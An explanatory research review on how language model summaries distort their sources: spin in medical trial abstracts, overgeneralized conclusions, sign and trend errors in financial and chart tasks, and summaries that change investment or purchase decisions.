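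The printed examples show how spin in an abstract can carry over into a summary. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarized a leukaemia trial from a neutral version of its abstract and from a spun one. It wrote from the neutral version that treatment A wasn't better than the regular medicine. When given the spun version, it wrote that the treatment hadn't really changed how long patients lived, but also that the treatment "was a good thing for survival". That summary also singled out girls as having done better than boys.

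Llama 3 8B did something similar with a study of whether education before chemotherapy reduces distress. According to its summary of the spun abstract, the information helped with specific worries "but not with feeling stressed overall". According to its summary of the neutral version, the information didn't really help people feel better. In all three pairs that Yun and colleagues print, the summary of the spun abstract still includes the null main result but adds a benefit, so counting reversed claims would miss the change.

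Other models rated these summaries in place of patients, and models are unusually sensitive to spin. A parent might respond to the leukaemia summary more or less favourably than GPT-4o Mini did. The researchers also tested their improved prompts only on ratings, so the drop from 3.38 to 1.14 doesn't show that the same prompts produce better summaries. All 22 models are now old. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

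### Can models detect spin?

Yun and colleagues' models averaged 67% accuracy. Other studies report much higher accuracy, mostly because they used different tasks and models.

Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 60 abstracts. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcomes. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open models judge whether a trial's reported outcome matched the one its researchers had planned to measure. The last column of the table gives the score for always choosing the more common answer.

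| Study | Question for the model | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Does this abstract contain spin? | 67% (mean of 22 models), 97% (best) | 50% |
| Perlis | Does this abstract contain spin? | 95.8% | 50% |
| Koechli and colleagues | Did the trial meet its primary outcome? | 97% (best model, title and abstract) | 58% |
| Ajdovec and colleagues | Do these two outcomes match? | 90% (three models voting) | 79% |

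Perlis used the same 60 abstracts as Yun and colleagues, the 30 pairs from the 2014 trial, so their results don't confirm each other independently. The scores of 95.8% and 67% differ mostly because the first is for one strong model and the second is an average that includes weak ones, some of which gave the same answer to every abstract. Perlis also gave GPT-4 Turbo a list of types of spin, while Yun and colleagues' prompt contained only a short definition. The abstracts had been public for about a decade, so they may have been in some models' training data.

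GPT-4 Turbo scored each abstract four times. In 10 of the 240 scores it reported spin where there was none, and it made no other errors. Perlis then ran it on 663 psychiatry abstracts, and it flagged 44.6% of them. If it wrongly flagged 9% of the clean abstracts, as it did in the test, the true share with spin would be about 39%. The 663 abstracts included successful trials, so this rate is not comparable with those in the earlier table of null trials.

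The 90% score from Ajdovec and colleagues is the least impressive, because always answering "different" would have scored 79%. Their 2,496 pairs of outcomes came from a separate collection and contained no abstracts. Comparing outcomes can reveal that researchers replaced a failed primary outcome with a successful one, but it can't detect optimistic language.

Koechli and colleagues drew their own sample of 250 trials and asked whether each had met its primary outcome, a more clear-cut question. Two people who checked the abstracts agreed on 97% of them before any discussion. The study comes close to measuring how often a model mistakes a failed trial for a successful one. In the sample, 104 trials had missed their primary outcome. When the best model, OpenAI's o1, saw only the conclusion of the abstract, it called at least ten of these trials successes, though it classified the same trials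 correctly after reading the title and full abstract.

In six of the ten, the conclusion didn't mention the primary outcome. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes. These conclusions misled the model without stating anything false.

The last two errors are true reversals. One trial compared chemotherapy with whole-body irradiation in children with leukaemia. The conclusion reported better survival with irradiation plus the drug etoposide, and o1 classed the trial as a success. But irradiation was the standard treatment, and the trial tested whether chemotherapy could replace it. The other trial compared two bone drugs, and again the older option did better. Both conclusions correctly identified the better treatment, but o1 seems to have misidentified it as the new one.

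When given the results, o1 usually read a null trial correctly. This fits the finding that doctors resist overstated conclusions when they can see the primary outcome. It is also a reason to be careful with tools that summarize only the final paragraph of an abstract. But answering a question about the primary outcome is easier than writing a summary, because the question identifies the result that matters.

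### Summaries that go further than the study

A model can also exaggerate a result when the source does not. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding, and they call a conclusion "generalized" if it has any of them. The summary can drop the limits on who was studied, so that "patients in this trial" becomes "patients". It can change the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces". Or it can turn a description into a recommendation.

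When models summarized abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The odds were 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B, but summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. When models summarized full articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

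Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries, or about four and a half times as many. The odds ratio of 39 is much larger because odds ratios exaggerate the difference between groups when the outcome is common.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Across models, this prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions.

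| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They tried only one wording, so the result doesn't show that every request for accuracy backfires. In the experiments on claims that models reject, an instruction to report only what the document states helped most models and hurt some.

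The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower when the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was set to 0 rather than 0.7. People who use a chatbot usually can't change this setting. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same texts, the results didn't change significantly, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the tendency.

These results give little evidence about how often summaries turn null results into benefits. None of the three kinds of broadening changes the direction of an effect, and a null result can stay null when a summary restates it in the present tense. For example, when a study found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense counts as a generalization, but many readers would find it harmless.

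Some of the other summaries do shift towards a benefit. One study concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar. That sentence leaves out the null result and adds a claim about safety. In another case, researchers concluded that a procedure on leg veins was safe and feasible, and DeepSeek described it as "safe and effective". Web-searching agents have also reported a benefit that reviewers had called uncertain.

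Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening relative to the source but did not check whether the source was right, so a model that copied a spun conclusion word for word would get a perfect score. Yun and colleagues' experiment covers copied spin but can't detect spin that a model adds to a neutral abstract. Researchers could measure the error rate directly by having models summarize neutral reports of trials with null primary outcomes, then counting the summaries that present the treatment as beneficial.

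### When the abstract is the answer key

Spin also affects how researchers grade summaries. Many scientific summarization benchmarks give a model the body of an article and compare its summary with the article's abstract. If the abstract contains spin, a summary scores higher for repeating it.

Suppose a simple metric scores summaries of the breast-cancer trial by counting how many of their words also appear in the published conclusion, which serves as the reference. "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" scores 10 out of 10. "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B" scores 6 out of 9, although it describes the primary result better. Widely used metrics such as ROUGE are more elaborate but also depend on overlap with the reference.

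Spin in the reference abstracts would have little effect on an average score, because most articles in these collections are not trials with null results. The effect would be almost entirely on summaries of null trials, which are the cases that matter here. Based on the audits' figures, more than half of the reference abstracts for these trials could contain spin, and a model that learned to write like them would score higher on the benchmark.

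An alternative is to compare abstracts with their articles. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) did this for 10,000 biomedical articles, using four automatic metrics, and found that the abstracts varied considerably in quality. On AlignScore, which estimates how well a source supports a text on a scale from 0 to 1, the median abstract scored 0.63 and the worst tenth scored below 0.47. Models trained on the better-supported abstracts did better than models trained on random samples of the same size.

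But the metrics often disagreed about which abstracts were bad. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement, and SummaC was almost unrelated to the other three. The scores also measure support in general rather than spin, so an abstract will look well supported if the authors wrote the same favourable conclusion in the article, as many do.

A reference for a null trial therefore has to come from somewhere other than the authors' prose. The simplest choice is the effect size and confidence interval for the primary outcome that the researchers registered before the trial. Hamdan and colleagues checked registry entries this way when they audited allergy trials by hand. Checking the registry takes longer than downloading an abstract, but it gives the grader a result that the authors could not reword after seeing the data.

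## Do models confuse gains and losses in financial reports, tables and charts?

Models sometimes turn a fall into a rise when they write about business figures, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens in financial summaries. The most detailed check of AI summaries of annual reports sorted wrong numbers into four types, none of which is a reversed direction. Studies of other tasks found that models got the sign or direction wrong in about 1 in 130 calculations and about 1 in 25 sentences describing charts.

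### Wrong numbers in summaries of annual reports

US-listed companies file a yearly report called a 10-K, which includes a section where managers explain the results. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had five models summarize this section for 1,000 reports. GPT-3.5 and a model from Cohere mostly failed at the task. The lead author checked every number in the other three models' summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports. The table shows the percentage of numbers that were wrong.

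| Type of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Wrong rounding | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Right number, wrong context | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| All errors, as reported | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

(The four types add up to less than the reported totals for Claude 2.0 and GPT-4.)

Reversals would mostly fall under the category "wrong context". Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns $75 million in profit into $75 million in debt. But the category also includes much milder cases, such as a summary that said subscriptions made up 89% of a company's revenue in 2018. The report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so it is hard to see what is wrong with the summary.

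The percentages imply about 14 context errors among roughly 620 numbers. Even if all 14 were reversals, they would affect only about 2% of the numbers.

However, many statements about direction contain no number. One GPT-4 summary said that net income and net sales had increased while gross profit had decreased as a percentage of sales. All three directions were right, but a check that starts from the numbers in a summary would have missed a mistake in any of them. GPT-4's summaries averaged 422 words and about six numbers, so this check probably missed most of their claims about direction.

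The models probably made fewer reversals because they copied many sentences from the reports. About a third of the sentences from Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, and 42% of those from Claude 2.1, were nearly identical to a sentence in the report. The models also took few numbers from tables, where a loss may appear only as a figure in parentheses. About 62% of the numbers in the reports appeared only in tables, compared with 8% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% in GPT-4's.

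A summary can confuse readers even when it copies the report's wording. In one report, cash flows from investing had "decreased" because the company spent less on acquisitions, and the summary repeated the word. Investing cash flow is usually negative because the company is paying money out. If it goes from –$100 million to –$72 million, it is correct to write either that spending decreased or that the signed figure increased.

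In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), who work at the bank BNY, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a related task. They had the models summarize invented passages about money-laundering cases, takeovers and regulatory proceedings, which contained similar names and figures to provoke mix-ups. A judge checked the summaries for errors, including a "negation flip", but the aim was to find ways of detecting errors in general, not to count each type.

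Asking for the summary several times and checking whether the answers differed rarely exposed an error. In 99% of the cases with an error, the software classified all the sampled summaries as having the same meaning. Some of them may still have differed in direction, because the software grouped summaries by overall similarity, and two texts that differ by a single "not" can be almost identical by that measure.

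### Sign errors in financial calculations

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) counts sign errors separately. The researchers wrote 290 templates for finance problems, such as calculating compound interest. A program fills in random numbers and works out the correct steps and answer. The researchers then examined six models' answers to the same 200 problems and put each in one category.

| Model | Wrong answers (of 200) | Sign or direction errors |
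|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59 | 1 |
| Fin-R1 | 122 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 132 | 1 |
| Mathstral | 153 | 4 |
| Finance-Qwen | 180 | 0 |

The rate ranged from 0.0% to 2.0%, with 9 errors in 1,200 answers overall. Most wrong answers came from bad arithmetic or misapplying a financial rule.

The counts are too small to rank the models. Finance-Qwen's count of zero sign errors is also misleading, because each answer could have only one error category. Finance-Qwen got 90% of the problems wrong, often by inventing information or producing garbled text, so a sign error would rarely have been the main fault.

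The category covers two different mistakes. A model can treat a decrease as an increase, which is a true reversal, or it can subtract in the opposite order from the reference solution. The printed example is of the second kind. GPT-5-mini wrote "Change = new - original ≈ -0.123", while the reference subtracts the new value from the old one. Suppose a profit margin falls from 0.500 to 0.377. Then

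$$\text{new} - \text{old} = -0.123, \qquad \text{old} - \text{new} = 0.123.$$

Both results mean that the margin fell by 0.123. GPT-5-mini used the ordinary meaning of "change", while the order of subtraction in the reference answer would suit a question about the size of a reduction. The disagreement matters only if the number is mislabelled, since "a reduction of –0.123" literally means a rise.

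The automatic scoring can't tell a difference in convention from a real reversal. It accepts an answer $\hat a$ if it is within 5% of the reference $a^*$:

$$\frac{|\hat a - a^*|}{|a^*|} \le 0.05.$$

When –0.123 is compared with 0.123, the left side is 2, which is 40 times the limit. So GPT-5-mini's answer scores no better than one that gets the direction wrong.

Grading software can also introduce sign errors. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract final answers from the models' text. They instructed it to keep negative signs and specifically not to change –0.2636 into 2636.0. Such a specific warning suggests that it had already made this mistake.

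The low rate may not apply to summaries, because the problems state every figure the model needs. The model doesn't have to find the right row of a table or recognize that parentheses mark a negative number. Xie and colleagues designed the problems this way to test financial reasoning separately from document reading. Summarizing can also be easier than solving these problems, since a summarizer can often copy the word "fell" without calculating anything.

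### Questions that span several years

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 7,500 questions about real filings from 43 companies. A third of the questions were about a single passage, a third about one company over several years, and a third about several companies. In the main test, each model received the passages it needed. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

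| Questions about | Average accuracy, 17 models | Human experts | GPT-5 with web search | GPT-5 answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 28.8% | 92.4% | 43.0% | 15.4% |
| Several years | 14.4% | 85.9% | 43.5% | 23.7% |
| Several companies | 10.1% | 82.7% | 43.6% | 28.6% |

Average accuracy fell by 14.35 percentage points when questions spanned several years and by about 18.6 points when they compared companies. (The paper's abstract lists these two drops in the opposite order.)

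GPT-5 also did worse on the harder questions, although its accuracy hardly changed. The share of its answers with factual errors rose by about half for questions about several years. Its accuracy stayed steady because it gave fewer incomplete answers to the harder questions, and incomplete answers did not count as correct even when they were accurate.

Jiang and colleagues have separate categories for two errors that involve direction. An invented trend is an insufficiently supported claim about how something developed over several periods. An invented comparison is an unsupported claim that one thing is more or less than another. Invented trends made up 8.43% of the errors on questions about several years, but the share of answers with an invented trend could be higher or lower. There were 4,834 more invented comparisons on questions about several companies than on questions about one passage,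 or about one extra case for every nine answers.

Neither figure is a reversal rate, because an invented trend may be the opposite of the true one or may appear where the filings show no trend. Three AI judges categorized the errors, and an error type counted if any one of them named it, which also raises both figures.

The paper's three worked examples are more informative about how reversals happen. In the first, a model had to compare a company's current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) between two years. It didn't find the assets and debts in the balance sheet, made up the ratios, and so reported the opposite trend.

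In the second, a model attributed another company's improving cash position to Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened. In the third, a share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model reproduced both percentages but swapped the years, which turned the fall into a rise.

In each of these errors, the model attached information to the wrong year or company, or had no real figures to compare. None involved a missed "not" or a confusion between "rose" and "fell". The swapped years would be especially hard to catch, because someone who searched the filing for 70% and 65% would find both. In the study of annual-report summaries, the swap would have counted as a right number in the wrong context.

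Extra training on financial text didn't prevent such problems. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, scored highest on questions about one passage (57.5%) but got only 9.7% on questions about several years. Jiang and colleagues think finance models fill gaps with familiar financial patterns. This resembles the earlier explanation that models fall back on what they learned in training, except that here the model fills a gap instead of contradicting the document.

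Outside a test, the software usually has to find the relevant passages first, which makes these errors more likely. When GPT-5 had to rely on search results, its accuracy on questions about several years was at most 18.8% in a sample of 500. For 57.6% of questions about several companies, the search didn't find passages for every company. A model given only one company's figures may still write a comparison without the data to support it.

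### Rising and falling lines in charts

A chart of a share price or a company's sales mostly shows whether the figure rose or fell, and researchers have counted direction errors in chart descriptions since at least 2023. In *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) trained small language models to write chart captions and checked 375 statements from one of them. They found 32 direction errors, which was 8.53% of all the statements and 16.5% of the 194 about trends. One caption said that Americans were eating more sweet corn when consumption had fallen.

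Some of the 32 errors are not strict reversals, because "stable" also counted as a direction. The captions were also very repetitive, so a single wrong trend may have been counted more than once. The chart format may have added errors too. The model read a text version that gave the position of each point, and vertical positions in web graphics are usually measured down from the top, so the numbers fall as a line rises.

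Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, compared six captioning systems, including GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They defined a "trend error" as a wrong direction or a wrong comparison between groups, and a "magnitude error" as a wrong degree of change, such as calling a gentle fall sharp. They found at least one factual error in 82% of the captions, but this figure is little guide to how often the direction was wrong, because a single wrong label was enough to fail a caption.

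The most useful count comes from *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 described 20 line charts on subjects such as finance and energy. The 80 descriptions contained 1,083 sentences and 199 errors. Wrong trend directions made up 22.1% of the errors, or about 44, which is 4.1% of all sentences. The rate among sentences about trends must be higher, since many sentences described titles, axes or single values instead.

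Models got the direction wrong about seven times as often as they got a number wrong, whereas wrong numbers were more common in the financial calculations. Wang and colleagues explain that the models rarely included anything that required calculation, so they had few chances to get a number wrong. To describe a trend, however, a model has to take in a long series of values at once. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that Google's share price rose throughout 2008, although it actually fell.

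The models received the data as a table, so these errors didn't come from misreading an image. But having the table seems to help. *MatplotAlt* (2025), which describes a tool for adding written descriptions to charts, found factual errors in 81 of 100 descriptions by GPT-4 Turbo. Of the methods that used GPT-4, the one that added the data table to the prompt produced the fewest trend errors.

Wang and colleagues went further and had software calculate the trends. Their system splits a series at its main peaks and troughs, computes statistics for each part, and gives these to the model. It then asks the model three times how the lines relate to each other and takes the majority answer. On a separate set of 75 charts, the system averaged 0.14 errors of all kinds per sentence, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4 alone.

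Giving a model calculated trends works only if the calculation is right. One version of the *MatplotAlt* tool detected trends with simple rules and passed the results to GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the trend errors in those descriptions came from the rules, and the model repeated them. A company that adds automatic trend labels to its reports could cause AI summaries to confuse gains and losses in the same way.

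Direction errors may not be the main problem in more recent systems. *ChartCap* (2025) lists the three major types of error in 100 captions as wrong highest or lowest values (20%), invented axes (13%) and missing data series (7%). But a wrong maximum can still imply a wrong direction. If a caption says sales peaked in the final year when they peaked in the first, readers will assume that sales grew.

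### Do falls become rises more often?

None of these counts separates falls reported as rises from rises reported as falls. In the four published examples, the sweet corn, the Google share price, the revenue share and Cadiz's cash position all went down or got worse, and the model reported the opposite. This is only a hint that models make this error more often than the reverse. If both errors were equally likely, all four examples would go the same way one time in eight by chance, and researchers don't choose their examples at random.

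A plausible reason for any tendency to report falls as rises is that many business figures grow over time, so a model that is unsure could do well by guessing "rose". If 80 of 100 charts show a rise and 20 show a fall, a model that always writes "rose" is right 80% of the time, and all 20 of its errors turn falls into rises. Researchers could test for this by giving a model each data series twice, once in the original order and once reversed, so that rises and falls are equally common.

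A tendency to report rises also doesn't always favour good news, since debts and costs can rise too. Of the four examples, only those about the share price and the cash position clearly turn bad news into good.

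## Can a summary reverse a decision without stating anything false?

A summary can report every rise and fall correctly and still mislead an investor by leaving out the facts that explain them. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that plain AI summaries of company documents changed a model's investment judgement in 25% to 32% of cases. They did not count how many of these changes were full reversals, and evidence from product reviews and news interviews suggests that few were.

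### Measuring a decision flip

A decision flip means that a reader draws a different conclusion from the summary than from the full source. The readers in this experiment were two small models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each read a document and gave probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: bearish (the share loses more than 5%), bullish (it gains more than 5%) and neutral (anything in between). The models had to judge only from the document, not from the share price or anything they already knew about the company.

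Lee and colleagues averaged three runs and took the most probable label as the decision. They then did the same with a summary in place of the document. If the decision from the summary differs from the decision from the source for $F$ of the $N$ documents, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F}{N}.$$

A second measure, total variation distance, gives the amount of probability that moved from one label to another:

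$$d_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|p_c(v) - p_s(v)\right|.$$

$p_s(v)$ and $p_c(v)$ are the probabilities of label $v$ after reading the source and the summary, respectively. The table shows three invented documents, with probabilities in the order bearish, neutral, bullish.

| Document | From the source | From the summary | Distance | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes, neutral to bullish |
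| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.25 | No |
| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes, bearish to bullish |

The flip rate is two in three. It counts A and C equally, although A was a close call and C was a complete reversal. It also does not count B as a flip, although the probabilities moved further in B than in A.

### Flip rates for filings and earnings calls

The documents were 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms, and covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. The researchers used the section of each filing where managers discuss the results. They asked GPT-5.4 mini to reduce each text to its 20 most important facts, one per bullet point. The summaries were less than 5% as long as the originals.

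After reading these summaries, the decision models changed their decision on 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these changes are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same text. When the models reread the full document instead, they changed their decision on 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The 7.0% averages about 3% for one model and 11% for the other, but both changed their decision on about 30% or more of the filings after reading a summary.

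Summaries from all four models that Lee and colleagues tested produced more than twice as many flips as rereading. In a test on 150 documents, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points moved the probabilities less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

Lee and colleagues describe the summaries as factually plausible, but they don't report checking for errors in the ones that reversed decisions. Some reversals may therefore come from mistakes such as the swapped years and wrong trends found in other financial tests.

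Their worked example also involves more than omission. Managers at Lockheed Martin, a defence company, said on an earnings call that they could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme. They also warned that the charges they had taken on older programmes did not rule out further problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary left out the warning and called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside", a stronger claim than the managers made. Gemini judged the full call neutral and this summary bullish.

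### Missing qualifications

Lee and colleagues think many flips happen because summaries keep the headline results and drop the facts needed to interpret them, which they call context. For example, a summary might report that revenue rose 12% but omit that an acquisition accounted for most of the increase. Context also includes caveats, comparisons and bad news that offsets good news.

To test this, they had a model split each document into atomic facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The earnings calls were shorter, so more of their context fitted into 20 bullet points.

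They then added some of the missing facts to the summaries that had caused flips and had the decision model read them again. Adding context restored the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% for context and 19% to 27% for the other facts.

This is good evidence that omission alone can change a decision, since the added facts were true and the rest of the summary stayed the same. But it leaves most flips unexplained, because nearly two thirds of the flipped filings did not return to the original decision, and about half of those that did might have done so with any added facts. The definition of context also made this result more likely, because the labelling model was told to consider whether removing a fact would change how the decision model interpreted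 a headline.

The summary prompt probably made the problem worse. It required exactly one fact per bullet point and prohibited combining facts, which makes it hard to attach a qualification to the result it qualifies. In an ordinary paragraph, the model could write that revenue rose mainly because of an acquisition, so the flip rate may be lower for summaries in that format.

### How far better summaries reduce flips

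The simpler of the two remedies is a new prompt that asks for the same number of bullet points but tells the model to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each figure. The second, which Lee and colleagues call Agentic Context Compression, has GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary with that prompt. An AI agent finds where the summaries disagree and searches the source for the relevant passages. It then chooses the summary that exaggerates less or, if they exaggerate about equally, the one that covers more of those passages.

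The agent can't edit the summaries, because its edits in early tests tended to remove the context again. The table also includes a simpler method, in which a model merges plain summaries from the two models without seeing the source.

| What the decision model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two plain summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
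| Summary with context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice of two summaries with context | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The audited method removes roughly half of the flips beyond those expected from rereading for filings, but only about a quarter for earnings calls, where the evidence is also weaker. With Gemini as the decision model, the flip rate for calls fell by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 10.4). With Claude it fell by 4.7 points, but the confidence interval includes zero.

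Most of the benefit for filings comes from the new prompt. The audited method did not clearly beat it on either kind of document, and cost about twice as much for earnings calls. Apart from any effect of context, the prompt may work partly because it tells the summarizer that a model will make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the bullet points, and asks it to preserve the direction of that judgement. People who ask a chatbot for a summary rarely say what decision they will use it for.

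Lee and colleagues also tried the audited method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They measured how well the product's ranking of companies matched the ranking by actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from the audited summaries scored 8.3% higher than forecasts from the full documents and 23.8% higher than those from plain summaries. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their data cover only three quarters, a short period for judging a stock forecast.

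If the 8.3% is real, it makes flips harder to use as a measure of harm. A summary that improves on the full document must sometimes lead to a different and better forecast. The flip rate would count that as a failure because it measures whether the summary preserves the decision reached from the full document, which may itself be wrong.

### How many flips are reversals?

Many flips probably involve the neutral label. On average, plain summaries of filings moved 0.153 of the probability between labels, compared with 0.050 for rereading. Some documents must have moved much further, but such a small average suggests many flips were close calls, like document A in the invented example.

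In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified the tone of each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative.

| Model | Reviews: any change of tone | Reviews: negative to positive | Reviews: positive to negative | News: any change of tone | News: full reversal either way |
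|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 0.8% |

Full reversals made up 10% to 17% of the tone changes in reviews and about 3% or less of those in news. If the same shares applied to company filings, plain summaries would swap bearish and bullish for at most about 5% of filings. This is a rough guess, because a forecast of returns is not the same as tone, and filings are very different from product reviews.

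When summarizing reviews, all four models turned negative reviews positive more often than they turned positive reviews negative, although the difference is small for Phi-3 Mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the first change in about 14 reviews and the second in about 2, a difference that would rarely happen by chance. The percentages are shares of all reviews, so if most of the reviews were positive, as product reviews usually are, the gap between the reversal rates for negative and positive reviews is even larger. But the most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened far more often than negative to positive.

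Lee and colleagues found that some of the models that wrote the financial summaries moved decisions towards bearish and others towards bullish. They show this in a plot of individual companies, but they don't name the models in each group or give an average shift for each model, so the size of the shifts is unclear. Summaries from any two of the four models led to the same decision for 75% of the documents on average. Part of the remaining disagreement is noise, since a decision model given the same text again made the same decision only about 90% of the time.

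In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had earlier reported a different pattern, in which ChatGPT exaggerated the tone of company documents, so that its summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals and its summaries of negative ones more negative. They withdrew the paper in October 2025, after one of them failed to replicate the key results.

### Do models hear the same tone in an earnings call?

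If models score the tone of the same text differently, a person's choice of chatbot could change a decision even without a summary. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls from 2024. Their sentiment scores mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models.

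They agreed much less about other qualities. The average correlation across all 13 measures was 0.52, and for integrity, one of the measures of corporate culture, it was 0.32. For counts of specific details such as names and dates, the correlation was only 0.23, even though the counting rules were spelled out. Newer models agreed more, but a substantial gap remained.

These differences can reverse a research finding. Boustanifar and Mansouri used each model's scores to estimate how qualities of the call, such as sentiment, relate to the share price's reaction. For sentiment, the relationship had the same sign with every model, although its size varied by up to 60%. For some other measures, the sign depended on the model.

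Models disagree more when they have to predict the effect of news. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six models whether news headlines were good or bad for the company's share price. One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four models rated this good for the share price over the next day, and two rated it bad. When the period was the next month, both bad ratings changed to good, one good rating changed to bad, and the other three changed to "unknown".

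A headline leaves out most of what an investor would want to know, such as the price of the stake, so each model has to make its own assumptions. The models may have agreed more on earnings calls because managers' answers average about 3,900 words and the models only had to describe the tone. A 20-point summary falls somewhere between the two, and becomes more like a headline as it drops more context.

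LeCompte (2026), in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes another finance paper, "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error", which separates what four models omitted from what they injected when summarizing risk disclosures and earnings calls from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. Of these two distortions, only omission can change a decision without stating anything false or unsupported. Boustanifar and Mansouri point out that two models can also score a text differently even when a model preserves all its information, so fixing omissions would not make models agree.

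### Do people change their decisions?

Models made the decisions in the flip experiment, and people may react differently. An analyst who follows Lockheed Martin would probably know that Golden Dome had no settled budget and could supply the missing caveat from memory, but the models were told not to use such knowledge. Models also reacted much more strongly than clinicians to spin in medical abstracts, so the models' flip rate may exaggerate the effect on experts.

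The clearest experiment with people, which is about shopping, appears in the later, published version of the study of tone, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

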